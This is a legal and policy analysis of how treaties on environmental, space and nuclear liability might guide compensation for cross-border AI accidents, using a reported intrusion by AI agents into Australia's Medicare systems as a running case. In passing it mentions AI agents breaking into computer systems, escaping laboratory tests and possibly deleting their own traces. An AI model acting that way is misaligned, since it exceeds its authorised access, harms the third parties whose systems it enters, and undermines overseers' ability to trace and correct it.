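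### Promises and unratified treaties

Governments promised in Principle 22 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration to cooperate in developing the law on liability and compensation for environmental damage abroad. They repeated the promise twenty years later in Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration, adding that they would cooperate "in an expeditious and more determined manner". The table shows what became of five treaties on the subject adopted since then.

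| Treaty | Adopted | Subject | Ratifications by the mid-2020s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention | June 1993 | Dangerous activities in general, mainly in Europe | None; it needs 3 | Not in force |
| Basel Protocol | December 1999 | Cross-border shipments of hazardous waste | About 12; it needs 20 | Not in force |
| Kiev Protocol | May 2003 | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | 1 (Hungary); it needs 16 | Not in force |
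| Antarctic liability annex | June 2005 | Environmental emergencies in Antarctica | About two-thirds of the 28 states that must all approve it | Not in force |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol | October 2010 | Damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms | More than 50; it needed 40 | In force since March 2018 |

None of these treaties makes states generally liable for harm caused by their companies. The Lugano, Basel and Kiev texts make private parties liable even when they are not at fault, and the Basel and Kiev texts cap that liability. The Antarctic annex covers both government and private expeditions, but a state is not liable for a private operator if it took appropriate measures to make the operator comply. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol, the only one of these treaties to have entered into force, has the weakest requirements on compensation. It requires governments to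 make companies repair the damage they do to biodiversity, but leaves compensation claims largely to national law.

Fear of liability only partly explains why states have been slow to accept liability treaties. The European Union passed a directive on environmental liability in 2004, which gave its members less reason to join the Lugano Convention or the Kiev Protocol. The Antarctic annex has been slow to take effect partly because a single state can hold it up. But the Basel Protocol's record should worry a forgoing state, because the protocol's parties are mostly developing countries, which are more likely to receive dangerous waste than to export it. A liability treaty cannot do much for victims if the states likely to cause the harm don't join.

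Governments have had more success agreeing on liability for oil spills. Well over a hundred states have joined a convention that makes shipowners liable even when they are not at fault, up to 89.77 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for the largest tankers. Oil importers finance a fund that can raise the total to 203 million. The industry pays, and every coastal state can see itself as a potential victim. Nuclear liability treaties also require the operator to pay first.

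### The exception in space

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. For collisions in orbit, it is liable only if it was at fault. A launching state is any state that launches an object or has somebody else launch it, or whose territory or facilities are used for the launch. A satellite can therefore have several launching states, and a victim may claim the whole loss from any of them. The convention does not cap compensation, but it defines damage narrowly, as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property.

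The convention covers private launches too, although they were still a distant prospect when governments adopted it. In the ILC record already mentioned, the speaker objected that governments had assumed states would carry out all space activities. That overstates the point, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already made states responsible for what their companies did in space. When private launches began, the United States passed part of the risk to the companies. To get a licence, an American launch company must insure against claims by outsiders, up to a maximum of $500 million. Above that, the government undertakes to cover a further layer of claims if Congress approves the money.

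Absolute liability makes claims much simpler. In July 1979, days before the American space station Skylab fell to earth, NASA's chief lawyer said that the United States would pay for any damage and that claimants would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) recount in *After the Fall* that debris came down over Australia but hurt nobody, and Australia made no claim. A country in Australia's position after the Medicare intrusion has no comparable promise from Washington.

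### What Canada got for Cosmos 954

The convention's one serious test had begun the year before with Cosmos 954, the Soviet satellite whose crash led Canada to complain of trespass. On 24 January 1978, the satellite scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, although the Soviet government said its reactor should have disintegrated completely on re-entry. In its statement of claim, available on the website of Japan's space agency as JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada described fragments with lethal levels of radiation and complained that Moscow gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor.

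Soldiers and nuclear officials searched for debris until October, with a break for the spring thaw. The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. It left out the cost of American help and what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. Australia's claim for the Medicare intrusion would shrink further if calculated the same way, because most of the investigators were presumably on the public payroll.

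Canada relied first on the convention, arguing that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. It added that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law. Canada also made a separate claim based on trespass alone, which Schwartz and Berlin considered extremely weak. The Soviet Union could also have disputed the main claim, because most of the money had gone on finding and removing debris, and the convention does not mention clean-up costs.

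The two governments met three times in 1980. On 2 April 1981 they signed a protocol under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite. Cohen (1981), in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash*, put the sum at $2.55 million, presumably in American dollars. The payment was just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent, and it came more than three years after the crash. The protocol does not acknowledge liability.

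This is a modest result for the strictest liability rule that states have accepted, but Canada did get money without having to prove that the Soviet space programme had been careless. Five years later, the Soviet government refused to pay anything for Chernobyl, having signed no such treaty for nuclear accidents. The damage and the politics also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the treaty's effect, but Canada clearly had a better starting point than West Germany.

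States could accept this rule because it seemed unlikely to cost them much. Only about half a dozen countries had launched a satellite on their own rockets by 1972, and governments ran nearly all the launches. Accidents on the ground were rare. According to a newspaper report quoted by Schwartz and Berlin, one country's debris had turned up in another at least 45 times before Skylab, and the only casualty was a Cuban cow. Debris was also easy to trace to its source. In the case of Cosmos 954, the Soviet Union had told the UN about the launch, one fragment bore Cyrillic letters, and a Soviet representative admitted the debris was Soviet. Launching states also benefited because other countries had to tolerate their satellites passing overhead.

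### Paying without liability

Climate change meets almost none of those conditions, since every country emits greenhouse gases and the losses are enormous and continuous. Small island states nevertheless got an article on loss and damage into the Paris Agreement of 2015. The United States and other rich countries insisted on a statement that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The statement is in paragraph 51 of the decision that adopted the agreement, not in the agreement itself.

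The clause stops a victim from basing a claim on that article, but it does not cancel claims under other rules. Several island states declared when they joined that they were giving up no rights under general international law, and the ICJ's climate opinion supports that position. Governments have since created a fund for loss and damage, again on the understanding that contributions do not involve liability. As with the Japanese fishermen after the Bikini test, wealthy states will sometimes pay if the payment is not described as a legal obligation. A forgoing state might accept such a payment after an accident, but it could not count on one.

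### What governments are afraid of

The Paris clause is the best evidence that governments fear unlimited liability. A cap does not seem to be enough to reassure them, because the Basel and Kiev protocols cap liability and still have not entered into force, while the space convention has no cap and about a hundred parties. Governments seem to care more about how often they expect to pay, and for whom.

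Sovereignty explains less of this reluctance, because a state that accepts liability can still regulate as it likes, provided it pays for the resulting harm. It is a stronger objection to treaties that would change national rules on who can sue and for what. The ILC gave the difficulty of harmonising national laws as one reason for choosing non-binding principles. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) observes that debates on AI liability also remain mostly national, partly because states want to keep control of new technologies.

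Protecting domestic industry probably matters a good deal, although governments seldom admit it. A country that makes its own companies pay more for accidents than their foreign competitors puts them at a disadvantage, so each country has a reason to wait for others to act first. The European Union has shown similar caution even within its own legal system. It has extended its strict product liability to software, but Tran notes that it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

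States also fear becoming defendants. This fear made Britain hesitate after Chernobyl and may explain why it later wanted the International Law Commission to drop the subject. But reciprocity can also help a treaty, because a state may accept a duty to pay if it expects to need the same protection. A state that forgoes AI development cannot offer that exchange, so it would have to offer something else, most obviously its own restraint.

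### Would the space bargain work for AI?

As with space flight in 1972, very few states would have to agree on a compensation treaty for frontier AI, because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. Tran doubts that governments will cooperate on compensation while they treat AI as an arms race. That concern is serious, but rivalry alone does not rule out a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the space convention during the Cold War.

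Private ownership makes agreement harder but need not prevent it. A government could copy the American launch rules and require a laboratory to insure its riskier tests. That insurance would be hard to price, because rocket insurers can study a long record of launches and model where debris would fall, but nobody has a comparable record for escaped AI agents.

AI accidents are also unlikely to be rare. States have apparently made only one formal claim under the space convention in more than fifty years, while OpenAI notified dozens of third parties of unwanted activity within a few months. Most of those incidents would not qualify as damage under the convention's definition. A treaty that copied the definition would therefore cost a state that develops AI little, but it would provide no compensation for the kind of accident that has happened so far. A wider definition would help victims more,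 but fewer states would sign the treaty.

The source of the harm may be clear when an agent escapes from a laboratory that keeps good logs, but it is much less clear when other companies have built on a model. Tran gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that makes a medical chatbot from an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm that offered it is the natural defendant, and the American company's liability is unsettled. A treaty could make every state involved liable for the whole loss, as the space convention does, but governments would then be liable for harm caused by foreign firms they cannot supervise.

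The possible size of an accident is another obstacle. A launching state could imagine paying for the damage if a reactor fell from orbit and contaminated a district, but no state could pay for the worst AI accidents that some experts fear. A state where AI is developed would therefore almost certainly demand a cap on its liability.

States are therefore unlikely to accept absolute liability for AI in general. The AI accident most like a satellite crash is an agent escaping while a laboratory tests an unreleased model. Few companies test frontier models, no customer has yet changed the model, and the government could require insurance and complete logs beforehand. If the laboratories can contain these tests as well as they say, a promise to pay for physical damage and lost services would cost their governments little. For products already in wide use, governments are much more likely to make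 the company pay up to a limit, as they did with the owners of oil tankers.

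## How nuclear liability treaties pay victims abroad, and whether AI could copy them

Governments that refused general liability for their companies' accidents still created a system to pay foreign victims of nuclear accidents. The plant's operator pays first, and under some of the treaties states then add public money. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western Europe, the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries everywhere, and a 1997 convention adds a shared fund. These treaties make claims fairly easy to win, but they provide too little money for a large accident. Most proposals to copy them for AI do not mention victims abroad.

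### One farmer's claim

The French nuclear power station at Cattenom is about ten kilometres from Luxembourg and also close to Belgium. Suppose an accident there contaminates pasture in Belgium and a dairy farmer has to throw away a season's milk. France and Belgium both belong to the Paris Convention and to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money to the compensation available under the Paris Convention.

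The farmer must prove that the accident caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. EDF, the state-owned company that runs the plant, can escape liability only on narrow grounds such as war. Amendments that took effect in 2022 removed an exemption for exceptional natural disasters. They also let victims recover the cost of preventive measures, such as the food restrictions that governments imposed after Chernobyl.

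Only EDF is liable, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Under this rule, called *channelling*, the farmer cannot sue anyone else, but does not have to find out which of many suppliers failed. Insurers can offer EDF more cover because they do not have to insure every supplier against the same accident.

EDF must hold insurance or other financial security for at least €700 million, the first of three tiers that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) describes. If claims exceed that sum, France provides the next €500 million and all the Brussels members share the last €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* puts the equivalent amounts before 2022 at about €6 million from the operator and €155 million in total. The farmer has ten years to claim for lost property, while people who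 fall ill have thirty because radiation can cause cancer decades later.

The farmer has to sue in France, although the cows were in Belgium. The French court must treat foreign and French victims alike, and the treaty's other members must enforce its judgment. A single court can divide limited money fairly, whereas courts in several countries might each award the whole sum to their own citizens.

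A farmer in Luxembourg would be worse off despite being nearer the plant. Luxembourg and Austria signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, according to the treaty record *Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy*. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) states that the liability principles apply only between countries in the treaties. That is broadly right, but since 2022 the Paris Convention has also covered damage in outside countries that have no nuclear installations. The Luxembourg farmer could therefore claim a share of EDF's €700 million, but none of the public money from the Brussels Convention.

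### Members and amounts

Most countries belong to no more than one of these systems. The Vienna Convention had 48 parties in January 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era*), but only 17 had accepted its 1997 amendments by April 2024 (IAEA, *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*). The table gives the guaranteed amounts, some in Special Drawing Rights (SDR). 300 million SDR is a little over $400 million.

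| Treaty | Members | Minimum cover for an accident | Public money beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as amended | 16 | €700 million | None |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | 13 | As in the Paris Convention | Raises the total to €1.5 billion |
| Vienna Convention, original text | 48 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Vienna Convention, as amended | 17 | 300 million SDR | None |
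| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | At least 12 | 300 million SDR | A shared fund |

The treaties set minimum amounts for an operator's liability. France limits EDF's liability to the minimum, while Germany and Japan set no upper limit for their operators. A 1988 protocol links the Paris and Vienna systems, so victims in one can claim against an operator in the other if both countries have joined the protocol.

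The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is the most relevant of these treaties to AI because the United States belongs to it. China belongs to none of them. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* lists 11 parties, and the UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* (2026) says Britain became another party on 1 January.

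Under this convention, the state where the accident happens must ensure that the first 300 million SDR is available. If that runs out, all members contribute to a fund. The IAEA says that countries with nuclear power provide more than 90 per cent of it, based on their reactor capacity. Half the fund is for victims in any member state, and the other half is only for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Victims in countries that have not joined get nothing from the fund.

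In January 2026 the convention's members adopted an amendment that would free states without reactors from contributing to its fund at all. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) acknowledges that many states have decided against nuclear energy and argues that a global system needs them as members. States that forgo AI development are in much the same position, and under a similar AI treaty they could draw on a fund that only the states developing AI paid for. But the nuclear amendment takes effect only once every member has ratified it, and Britain had not done so by April.

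The fund is also small. The treaty sets most contributions at 300 SDR per megawatt of a reactor's heat output. At that rate, contributions for the roughly 180 reactors the IAEA counted in member countries in 2023 would total about $200 million.

### The American pool

The United States has far more money available under its own law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes three layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more, and the government backs both.

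The industry collects the $13 billion only after an accident too large for the first layer. Every reactor's owner then has to pay a share, even if its own plant ran perfectly, so each company has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. The promise of government money is vague: if an accident at a power station exhausts the pool, the act commits Congress only to review the disaster and take whatever action it considers necessary. Foreign victims of an accident in the United States can claim under the act, but they can't vote for the Congress that would decide whether to provide more money.

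No accident has come close to exhausting the pool. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

### Fukushima and three cents on the dollar

Losses from the 2011 Fukushima accident far exceeded the cover. Japanese law required the operator, TEPCO, to hold ¥120 billion in security for the plant and made it liable without limit for the rest. By the mid-2020s TEPCO had paid out more than ¥10 trillion (nearly $70 billion at recent exchange rates), including decontamination costs, or over eighty times the security. The whole American pool would have covered about a fifth of that amount, and the €1.5 billion under the Brussels convention would have covered 2 to 3 per cent.

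TEPCO could pay only because the Japanese government set up a body to finance it, which TEPCO and other electricity companies have been repaying. The government had strong political reasons to do this because nearly all the victims lived in Japan. Those reasons would have been weaker if most of the claimants had been foreigners.

American sailors who had taken part in the relief operation sued both TEPCO and General Electric, which had designed the reactors, in California. The courts dismissed the case against General Electric under Japan's channelling rule and left the claim against TEPCO to the Japanese courts.

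Suppose that an AI accident does $50 billion of damage abroad and a treaty modelled on the nuclear ones makes $1.5 billion available. If the money is shared in proportion to losses, each claimant gets three cents on the dollar, so a hospital that lost $10 million would receive $300,000. If the accident also did $50 billion of damage in the state that developed the AI, treating foreign and domestic claimants equally would reduce the payment to one and a half cents. A pool the size of the American one would pay 27 cents on the dollar if it covered only the foreign claims.

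The nuclear model compares much better with present law for smaller accidents. If an escaped AI agent did $200 million of damage to foreign hospitals, $1.5 billion would cover all of it, and the hospitals would not have to prove that the laboratory or its government had been careless.

### What the AI proposals would give a foreign victim

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) is the most direct attempt to copy the nuclear model. Trout would make the developer of a frontier model solely and strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability. He does not mention victims abroad. A statute based on his proposal could include them, as Price-Anderson does, or leave them out.

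In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers against risks too large for any insurer, in return for a fee on each large training run. The fee would depend on the risk estimated in a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. Trout recommends spending the fees on programmes in the public interest, including safety research. Foreigners would benefit if this made accidents less likely, but he does not say whether they could claim on the indemnity.

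In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures that goes further in some respects. It would make every frontier developer that contributed to a harmful model liable for the whole loss, without proof of fault. It covers training as well as release, so an escape during a test could qualify. The bill does not cap liability, but it also does not require insurance or create a compensation fund, so victims would depend on the developer being able to pay.

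The bill does not name foreign victims, though one clause might admit them. It applies to harm within the enacting state, but also wherever the developer had made the model available in that state or somebody had used it from there. That describes the leading models in almost every American state. However, the harm must reach one of several thresholds:

- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 people with substantial injury or illness;
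- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The last threshold would rarely help foreigners, because the bill defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States or to the enacting state. If an agent shut down hospitals in Kenya, the bill would apply only if the agent killed or injured many people or did very great damage to property. The Medicare intrusion would meet none of the thresholds.

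Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would rely more on ordinary lawsuits. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he compared AI companies to keepers of wild animals, who are liable for injuries the animals cause even if the keepers took care. He thought negligence would be hard to prove, because nobody has established what counts as reasonable care in containing a frontier model and the developer holds most of the evidence. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

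Weil has also proposed punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* explains that once a disaster would bankrupt a company, ordinary liability no longer discourages a larger one, because the extra damage costs the company nothing. A court should therefore use a smaller accident to charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. This is the only one of these ideas under which a victim like Australia might receive much for an intrusion that did little damage, provided an American court would hear the case. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that courts have been reluctant to award high multiples of the actual loss. Trout adds that such awards would send developers a confusing signal, and that a company might prefer to spend its money on lawyers.

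Only Tran, among these writers, focuses on harm across borders, but she deliberately does not design an institution. One of her examples is close to what a forgoing state might want. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault or go to court. She doubts that governments should pay for AI accidents this way, because vaccination is a public good while most AI development is a commercial business, so taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Her objection is much weaker if the companies fund the compensation.

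In October 2026 two US senators announced a bill that could make companies liable when their AI agents break into computers, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Later that month a panel at the Congressional Internet Caucus discussed compulsory insurance for AI on the Price-Anderson model, according to Keith's *Panel* (2026).

### Who the operator would be

A nuclear power station has one licensed operator, whereas an AI system may have a developer, a company that builds a product on the model, and a user who sets the task. Tran considers it close to impossible in practice to choose which of them should be liable. The small firms that adapt a model, particularly in poorer countries, could not pay for a large accident, while the original developer may know nothing about what those firms have built.

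Trout would assign liability to the developer. He argues that developers can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, and that users have less influence as systems become more autonomous. His argument is convincing for tests of unreleased models, where the developer is also the user, and reasonable for models that a company runs on its own servers. It is weakest for models with published weights, which the developer no longer controls. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still hold the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable harm for five years after releasing the weights.

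The hardest cases involve agents from several companies. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. No human chose the combination, and the harm may come from how the agents interact. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan points out that it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

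Under the nuclear treaties, if more than one operator may be liable and nobody can separate the damage, the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them, and they divide the cost later. The model bill applies the same rule to AI developers. This would spare a foreign victim most of the argument over who caused which damage, although a developer could complain that it was paying for another company's mistake. The law would also have to stop developers from using contracts to pass the cost to their customers. According to Dickinson Wright, one major provider's terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

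### Whether insurers could price the risk

Insurers prefer to cover losses that happen at random, have a known maximum and resemble past losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a standard list of such conditions to AI. Catastrophic AI accidents fit these conditions badly, partly because insurers lack past cases to draw on. Reactors also usually fail one at a time, while the same flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

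Trout replies that insurers faced a similar lack of data when nuclear power was new. They formed pools, hired engineers to inspect the plants and modelled how an accident might unfold. The American nuclear industry later set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose warnings to one company's board led to the removal of two senior executives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a single specialist insurer, preferably owned by the developers themselves, could do the same for AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. He also admits that insurance can make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for the accident.

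The nuclear precedent is mixed evidence that prices encourage safety. Trout himself notes that the American government charged nuclear operators for its indemnity according to each plant's maximum power, so careful operators paid as much as careless ones. Frontier models also change much faster than reactors, so an inspection from six months ago may be little help in judging the latest model.

Accurate pricing matters less to a foreign victim than to the insurer. An insurer that sets the premium too low loses money, but it still pays the victim as long as it is solvent. The more serious danger is that insurers refuse cover or exclude the accidents that matter most. A government that made insurance compulsory would then have to provide the cover itself or stop the laboratory from running its tests.

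### Whether anyone could trace the damage

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove where the damage came from. The wind direction pointed to the source of the Chernobyl fallout. But Weil writes that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in and still could not identify the model responsible until OpenAI came forward. A smaller victim would be even less likely to identify the model.

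Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of each exchange between agents, so that investigators can follow a task from one company's system to the next. The requirement would help most with commercial products, whose makers have customers and regulators to satisfy, but would help little if an agent ran on a stolen copy of a model or deleted its own traces.

The nuclear treaties have never completely solved the problem of proving what caused a harm either, since nobody can tell whether a particular cancer came from a reactor. They work best for losses such as a farmer's contaminated milk, where a laboratory can measure the contamination. An AI treaty would similarly work best for intrusions and outages that leave good records.

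### Whether a cap subsidises danger

If the law limits a company's liability to $1.5 billion and its experiment could do $50 billion of damage, the company has no legal reason to worry about the other $48.5 billion. Possible victims carry that risk without being paid for it, so the cap is in effect a subsidy from them to the company. This is hardest to justify when the victims live in a forgoing state, which has no part in the industry.

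Trout replies, with good reason, that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. Victims therefore get more from a cap set well above the company's own resources, with compulsory insurance for the full amount, than from unlimited liability. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But a forgoing state might well want them to do less. The existing nuclear caps are also too low to meet his condition. EDF could pay far more than €700 million, so the French limit protects the company at the victims' expense.

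*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers a different defence, arguing that a government that promises to cover the largest losses can demand better security and more openness in return, and that the American nuclear scheme has even earned the government a modest profit. The first point is sound if the government makes those demands. The profit proves little, because the United States has never had an accident large enough for the government to have to pay.

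Trout also argues that insurance would be unaffordable without a cap on liability. But an insurer can limit its own policy even if the law does not limit what the company owes. Japan required nuclear operators to carry a fixed amount of cover but left their liability unlimited, which is why TEPCO still owed the victims of Fukushima everything above its ¥120 billion of cover. An AI law could likewise require a fixed amount of insurance and leave the company liable for the rest. Foreign victims could then claim from a guaranteed sum and, beyond it, from whatever the company could pay.

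## Where a harmed state can bring a claim, and what it can obtain

A right to compensation is worth little if the victim has nowhere to claim it. After the Medicare intrusion, Australia could in theory have brought a claim against either the United States or OpenAI in an international tribunal or a national court. It does not appear to have done so. Instead, it complained to OpenAI and began to change its own law.

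### Australia's response

On 24 September 2026, the day he telephoned Altman, Albanese announced that his department would lead a taskforce to review the incident. He also referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to the transcript of his *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine whether Australian offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate. The terms covered AI companies' duties to report incidents and cooperate, but not a claim against another state.

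OpenAI then apologised and promised to set up its own Australian task force to prevent further break-ins, The Queenslander reported in *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome a law requiring them to report their agents' data breaches. They acknowledged that they could still choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

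On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* described plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The review had also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, noted that the announcement gave no start date or thresholds for deciding which companies or models the rules would cover.

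These reforms are unlikely to bring a penalty for the June intrusion, because a new offence would not normally apply to earlier conduct. By November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action. It was still unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

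Future victims may also have to accept weaker punishment in exchange for early warning. The parliamentary committee's final report proposes barring regulators from penalising a company based on what it must report to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises its 46 recommendations). Companies would probably report more under this rule, but their reports may be the only evidence that an intrusion happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

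No formal Australian protest to Washington is publicly known. One likely reason is that the American government was a victim too. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reported that AI agents had also got into websites of the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest. Australia could still send a diplomatic note reserving its right to claim, as Britain did after Chernobyl.

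### Consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction

To sue the United States at the ICJ, Australia would first need American consent. A state can consent through a treaty clause or by agreeing to submit a particular dispute. It can also make a standing declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made one. About 75 states, including Australia, have standing declarations, but many of these declarations exclude important kinds of dispute.

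The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its declaration, while Nicaragua was suing it over its support for the contras. France withdrew its declaration in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The People's Republic of China has never made one. Britain still has a declaration, but it excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, so Australia, India and Kenya could not use it to sue Britain over an accident at a British laboratory. Germany and Japan could, because both have made declarations. Britain also excludes claimants that made their declarations less than a year before suing, so a forgoing state should make its declaration well in advance.

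A government may also consent to a court's jurisdiction after another state has sued it. France did so twice in the 2000s, in cases that the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti brought over criminal proceedings in France. A state facing a large bill for an AI accident would have much less reason to agree.

Even a state that wins its case may receive nothing. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for acts that included laying mines in its waters. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991, before the court had set the amount. The Council's other permanent members, including China, Britain and France, have the same veto.

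Australia could seek a legal ruling without American consent by persuading the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, though the opinion would not oblige anyone to pay. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion, which the Assembly requested by consensus in 2023. A similar request could be about whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers AI agents. The question would have to be general, because the court may refuse to give an opinion that would in effect decide a dispute between two states without their consent.

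### Tribunals for one dispute, commissions for many

Two governments can also set up their own tribunal, as the United States and Canada did for the Trail smelter. They agree beforehand on the judges, the law and the questions to decide, so neither risks a ruling on anything else. The two countries set up another in 1965 for Gut Dam, a Canadian dam in the St Lawrence River that American landowners blamed for flooding around Lake Ontario. Three years later Canada settled claims of about $650,000 for $350,000.

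A claims commission can handle many victims, so it would suit a case in which an escaped AI agent had damaged many systems. By October 2026, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The United States and Iran created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis, and it has awarded more than $2.5 billion to American claimants. It could pay them because the United States had frozen Iranian assets, and Iran agreed to put $1 billion of that money into an account for successful claims. Ethiopia and Eritrea set up a commission after their 1998–2000 war, but without such an account. In 2009 it awarded each country more than $160 million, and neither is known to have paid the other.

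New Zealand's dispute with France over the *Rainbow Warrior* shows how a smaller country can bring a stronger one to a settlement. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand demanded at least $9 million and France offered at most $4 million. Both agreed to let the UN secretary-general decide, and he ordered France to apologise and pay $7 million.

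The sinking was a deliberate attack, so it is a poor guide to how much compensation a state could get for an accident. But it shows why a powerful state might agree to a binding decision. New Zealand had imprisoned two of the agents, and France wanted them back. France could obstruct New Zealand's butter exports to Europe. The secretary-general ordered New Zealand to transfer the prisoners to a French military base for three years, and France not to oppose a specified volume of butter imports. Australia has no comparable leverage over the United States, though it has some influence over OpenAI.

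### Suing the company

OpenAI is not immune from lawsuits, and Australian courts can generally hear claims against a foreign company over damage in Australia. If OpenAI ignored a judgment, Australia could pursue the company's Australian assets and income or ask an American court to enforce the judgment. American courts generally enforce foreign damages awards, but not foreign fines. The planned regulator's penalties would therefore work only against companies that have assets in Australia or want to do business there.

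OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from a large data centre that a developer plans to build in Australia, and both projects were still awaiting clearance in October, The Straits Times reported. A forgoing state with a small market and no such projects would find it harder to influence a foreign company.

The smelter at Trail was also the subject of *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco*, the best-known successful suit in a victim's own courts. Between 1930 and 1995 the smelter dumped at least 8.7 million tons of slag, a furnace waste, into the Columbia River, which carried much of it into Washington State. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered Teck, the Canadian owner, to study the contamination. Teck objected that American law did not apply to a plant in Canada.

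Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, members of the Colville Confederated Tribes, sued in 2004 to enforce the order. Two years later a federal appeals court let the case proceed, because the slag was releasing toxic metals on the American side of the border. In 2018 it upheld an award of more than $8.25 million to the tribes for the cost of investigating the pollution and bringing the case. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal had refused to award the American government its investigation costs, but the tribes recovered theirs in a national court under a statute that makes polluters pay such costs. A victim of an AI accident would need a similar law.

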